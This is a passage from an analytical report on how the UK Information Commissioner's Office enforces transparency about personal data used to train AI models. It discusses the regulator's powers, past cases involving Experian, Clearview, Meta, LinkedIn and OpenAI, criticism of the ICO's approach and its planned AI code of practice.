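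A broken promise to the ICO could still count against a developer indirectly. When the ICO sets a fine, it must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and how far it cooperated in putting things right. A company that agreed in 2026 to explain its purposes, and still hadn't done so two years later, would struggle to claim it had overlooked the matter. Any improved notice a developer publishes must also be true. If a developer tells people that it excludes certain websites and then trains on them, it has probably broken the transparency principle, whatever it promised the regulator.

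### The ICO's powers if a developer fails to deliver

The ICO's formal powers come mainly from the Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament extended in 2025. They range in severity from demanding information to imposing a fine.

| Power | What the ICO can do | Possible use against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Require answers and documents by a set date | Ask which sites the developer scraped and when it first told people |
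| Assessment notice | Inspect premises, records and systems to check compliance | Compare the public notice with the training data and the internal assessment |
| Enforcement notice | Order a company to take steps, or to stop processing | Require a new notice, or forbid training until the company publishes one |
| Penalty notice | Fine the company | Punish a serious breach, or a failure to obey one of the other notices |

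An information notice is the mildest of these powers, but the ICO can ask a court to order compliance, and knowingly giving a false answer is a criminal offence. The 2025 Act also lets the regulator summon people for interview and, as part of an assessment notice, require a company to commission and pay for a report from an approved expert. Such a report would be well suited to checking the promises about safeguards, because the expert could test whether a filter removes what the developer says it removes.

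The ICO seems unlikely to use these powers soon against a cooperating developer. A&O Shearman's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* notes that the ICO may refrain from formal action under its 2025 strategy if it sees substantive evidence of improved outcomes, and that it planned formal audits only for police forces.

The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) confirms. This higher limit applies to breaches of the transparency rules and to disobeying a formal notice. The percentage applies once turnover passes £437.5 million, so a company with a turnover of £100 billion could be fined up to £4 billion.

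Actual fines are much smaller. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, totalling £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices. Reddit's £14.47 million fine over children's data and the outsourcing company Capita's £14 million fine after a cyber-attack made up nearly nine-tenths of that total. The fines that Bishop and colleagues discuss mostly concern security or children, and they mention none for failing to tell adults about AI training.

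A company can appeal against a fine to a tribunal, which may reconsider the amount as well as the law. Rose (2026), in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach*, reports that a tribunal upheld the firm's fine in November and accepted that its deterrent element was justified. That reasoning would help the ICO defend a fine meant to influence other developers, although a leak of clients' files is easier to recognise as a serious breach than an unclear paragraph in a privacy notice.

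### What the ICO would have to prove

A transparency case would begin with the text of the notice, but that would rarely be enough. The ICO would have to show that the UK GDPR applied to the company, that the company had processed personal data for training, that it had failed to give people some required information clearly and on time, and that no exception excused it. Under the civil standard of proof, the ICO must show that each point is more likely than not. To impose a fine, it must also justify the amount based on factors such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

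A missing item is the easiest failure to prove because the notice itself is the evidence, for example when it gives no retention period for scraped pages and no way of working one out. To prove lateness, the ICO needs internal evidence of when the crawler copied the data, which an information notice could help it obtain. Vagueness is the hardest to prove, because a developer that names only "publicly available information" as its source could cite the recital on data from various sources in its defence.

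The law makes developers responsible for demonstrating their compliance, so the ICO doesn't have to do all the work itself. Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) concludes from the 2024 consultation response that the ICO expects organisations to demonstrate how their transparency measures work. A developer that had tested its notice on ordinary readers could present the results to a tribunal as evidence.

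The most relevant British precedent is discouraging for the regulator. In October 2020 the ICO ordered the credit reference company Experian to change how it told people about its marketing business, which used data on nearly every adult in the UK, mostly without their knowledge. A tribunal found in 2023 that Experian should have notified around five million people whose data came from public sources such as the open electoral register, but it otherwise largely sided with the company. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the ICO's appeal in April 2024, three and a half years after the order.

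Experian was a British company that knew the addresses of the people in its files. A foundation model developer has a stronger argument that writing to people would take disproportionate effort, and it may be based abroad. The ICO's position on foreign companies improved in October 2025, when the Upper Tribunal accepted that the UK GDPR could apply to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces for foreign police forces and other agencies. The ICO had fined Clearview in May 2022, and the more than three years of litigation that followed were mostly about whether the regulator had jurisdiction.

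These cases help to explain why the ICO would rather negotiate. People benefit more if a developer changes its notice in six months than if it fights an order until 2030. But developers' lawyers also know about the Experian case, and they have less reason to make difficult concessions if they think the ICO wants to avoid a tribunal.

### The earlier changes at Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft

The ICO had engaged with AI developers about training before it set up the 2025 programme, and the results give some idea of what to expect from the October promises.

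Meta paused its plan to train on UK users' posts in June 2024, after the ICO raised concerns, and announced on 13 September that it would resume the plan with changes. It notified adults in the Facebook and Instagram apps that it would use their public posts, comments, photographs and captions, and explained how to object using a form it had made simpler and easier to find. Meta said it would respect objections people had already made and would not use private messages or the accounts of under-18s.

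On the same day, the ICO published a statement on what it expected of any company training on user data. RPC reports that, besides clearer explanations and a simpler way to object, the ICO asked for a thorough data protection impact assessment, a document that identifies the risks to people and how the company will reduce them. A company that can't reduce the risks to an acceptable level should consult the ICO before starting. The ICO also said that it had not approved Meta's processing and that Meta remained responsible for complying with the law.

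LinkedIn's case moved faster. In September 2024, users discovered that LinkedIn had already switched on a setting that allowed AI training on their data. According to RPC, the lack of a clear opt-out was one of the ICO's main concerns. By 20 September, LinkedIn had suspended training on UK members' data. A year later, it announced that it would resume on 3 November 2025. It told members that it would use their profile details and public posts unless they turned the setting off, and that it would not use their private messages.

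The regulator obtained a pause of more than 13 months and proper advance warning for users, but LinkedIn still trains on their data by default. Users could opt out before the training began, but anyone who missed the announcement contributed their data, as they would have in 2024.

The Microsoft change is harder to identify, because the ICO gave no dates in its January 2026 statement about the three companies and did not specify which company made which changes. Its best-documented exchange with Microsoft concerned Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so people can search for things they have seen on their computer. The ICO made enquiries in May 2024, after researchers and journalists raised concerns, and in June Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. If this is the change the ICO meant, it was useful for privacy but had little to do with training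 foundation models.

In the same January statement, the ICO estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and wrote that "these users will benefit from our changes". That claim is too broad, because the figure covers AI users in general, many of whom may never have used the products in question.

On this evidence, engagement works best when the company has accounts, can message its users and has not yet started training. Stopping LinkedIn took the regulator very little effort because a setting controlled the flow of data. None of the three cases is much guide to handling scraped data. A notification on Instagram does not help the man on the debt-advice forum, and the ICO's only comparable success for non-users is Anthropic's revised policy.

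### Formal action over Grok and ChatGPT

The ICO is formally investigating X and xAI. Sexual images prompted the investigation, but Bishop and colleagues report that it also covers whether Grok processes personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether it has adequate safeguards against harmful and manipulative outputs. When Stan reported on the investigation in October, it had been running for eight months without a published outcome.

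Comparing the two methods on speed would be unfair, because the ICO asked the ten developers for improvements, whereas with X and xAI it must gather evidence that could survive an appeal. But the ICO stopped supervising xAI when the investigation began, so for now xAI is under less pressure than Apple to make ordinary improvements to its notices. A ruling on Grok could eventually have more effect than any of the voluntary changes, because it would state what the law requires and other developers would have to take it into account.

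Italy has gone further than the UK in taking formal action over AI training. In December 2024 its data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had breached the principle of transparency and its duty to inform people. It also criticised OpenAI for failing to report a data breach and for lacking a way to check users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

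The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, explaining how ChatGPT collected the data of users and non-users for training and how people could object. This was a more serious attempt to reach non-users than anything the British programme is reported to have produced. A radio advertisement might be the only notice the man on the forum would come across without looking.

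A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled the fine in March 2026. The annulment doesn't establish that OpenAI's explanations were adequate, since a court can annul a fine for reasons unrelated to the quality of a notice. But regulators who want to use the case to warn other companies can no longer cite a fine that still stands.

Italy's temporary restriction of ChatGPT in 2023 was more effective than its fine. The restriction led to a new privacy notice within weeks, while the fine came only at the end of 2024 and did not stand. OpenAI, like LinkedIn, changed its behaviour quickly when it could not use the data or offer the product until it did. The ICO's closest equivalent is an enforcement notice forbidding further processing. A credible threat of one would probably concern a developer about to start a training run more than a fine it might have to pay years later.

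### Criticism of the ICO's approach

Neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business quotes an outside critic of the October report. Jameson finds that the report's expectations differ in detail from the European ones, but this is more analysis than complaint. Existing criticism concerns earlier episodes or the ICO in general, so it isn't a judgment of the promises, which the critics had not yet seen.

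LinkedIn's use of personal data to train AI came to light in September 2024. Mariano delli Santi, legal and policy officer at the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, responded that opt-outs were wholly inadequate because the public can't be expected to monitor every company that decides to train AI on their data. He wanted companies to ask for consent. His point about monitoring applies even more to people who don't use a company's services, although asking for consent is hardly practical for scraped pages.

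In November 2025 more than 70 academics, lawyers and organisations, including the Open Rights Group, asked Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, for an inquiry into the ICO. They said its enforcement had collapsed. Their main example was its decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of data about Afghans who had worked with British forces. That case did not involve AI, but it drew the same complaint that the ICO prefers advice and persuasion even when the harm is serious.

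Someone who complains to the regulator that a developer has broken its promise may also wait a long time for an answer. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO has been threatened with legal action over thousands of complaints it allegedly ignored, and that critics likened its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the previous year's total. Bishop and colleagues report that it assessed and responded to 69.5 per cent within six months, down from 98.4 per cent.

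Bishop and colleagues are more favourable about enforcement. They write that the year's large fines show that a regulator "often described as lacking teeth" can impose serious penalties where appropriate, though they wonder whether several investigations happened to finish in the same year. They also report that the ICO formally investigated only 2 per cent of data breach reports and closed 91 per cent with informal advice. Organisations often report minor breaches themselves, so the low rate of investigation doesn't by itself show weak enforcement, but companies will conclude that cooperating usually keeps them clear of formal action.

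According to Poireault, the ICO said in October that it would continue to regulate AI in a "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate" way, though it was not answering any particular critic. It defends its approach more fully in its annual report, arguing that the number of investigations and fines is a poor measure of success and that its aim is to change behaviour and prevent harm.

That is true, since a fine in 2029 wouldn't help somebody who could have objected in 2026. But if the ICO is to be judged by changed behaviour, it needs to show the change, and the public doesn't have enough detail to see one for eight of the ten developers. The critics need to explain why a fine would have produced better notices sooner, which the Experian and OpenAI cases make difficult. Their argument about deterrence is stronger. The ten companies will probably cooperate more fully if they believe the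 ICO would eventually use its powers against one of them, which it has not yet done over training data.

### The planned statutory code

The ICO is preparing a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, as required by regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026. The code would carry more legal weight than the ICO's reports and guidance. It must cover personal data used in developing AI as well as in operating it, so training falls within its scope, and it must deal with children's data.

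The regulations impose no new duties on businesses, and a developer that departs from the finished code would not automatically break the law. But Arnold & Porter explain that courts must take such a code into account in relevant proceedings, and the ICO must do so in enforcement decisions. In a dispute over whether "publicly available information" adequately describes a source, the ICO could then cite a code that had been through Parliament. At present it would have to rely on the general wording of Article 14 and its own opinion.

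The code could also settle how much developers must disclose. A&O Shearman noted that in 2024 the ICO left unclear, among other points, how transparent developers must be when they get personal data from third parties. A useful code might specify whether developers must name the websites they scraped, how they should publicise a notice for non-users, and how long before training they should publish it. It would apply to every developer subject to UK law, including xAI and the smaller companies outside the supervision programme.

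The code can't go beyond the legislation. If the UK GDPR doesn't require a searchable list of sources, the code can recommend one as good practice but can't make it compulsory. The Government may change the underlying rules before or after the code appears.

The timetable for the code has already slipped. In early 2026, Slaughter and May expected the code that year (*ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*). In February, the ICO was still working with the Government on the secondary legislation needed for the code, as part of a plan for a single set of rules on developing and using AI, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026). By August, Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. An independent panel must consider the draft before ministers lay it before Parliament, which could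 delay it further.

DIGIT reports that the ICO will also use the responses to its call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November, to develop the code. That makes sense, but it adds a large and fast-changing subject to a document that already has to cover recruitment software, chatbots and model training, so the passage on privacy notices could end up short.

Meanwhile, the ten developers are rewriting their notices without the code. Apple could fulfil its promise this winter and find in 2027 that the code calls for more, such as the names of the sites its crawler visited. A developer that has promised very little has some incentive to wait for the code before doing anything else, and without published deadlines, people outside the ICO would find it hard to notice the delay.
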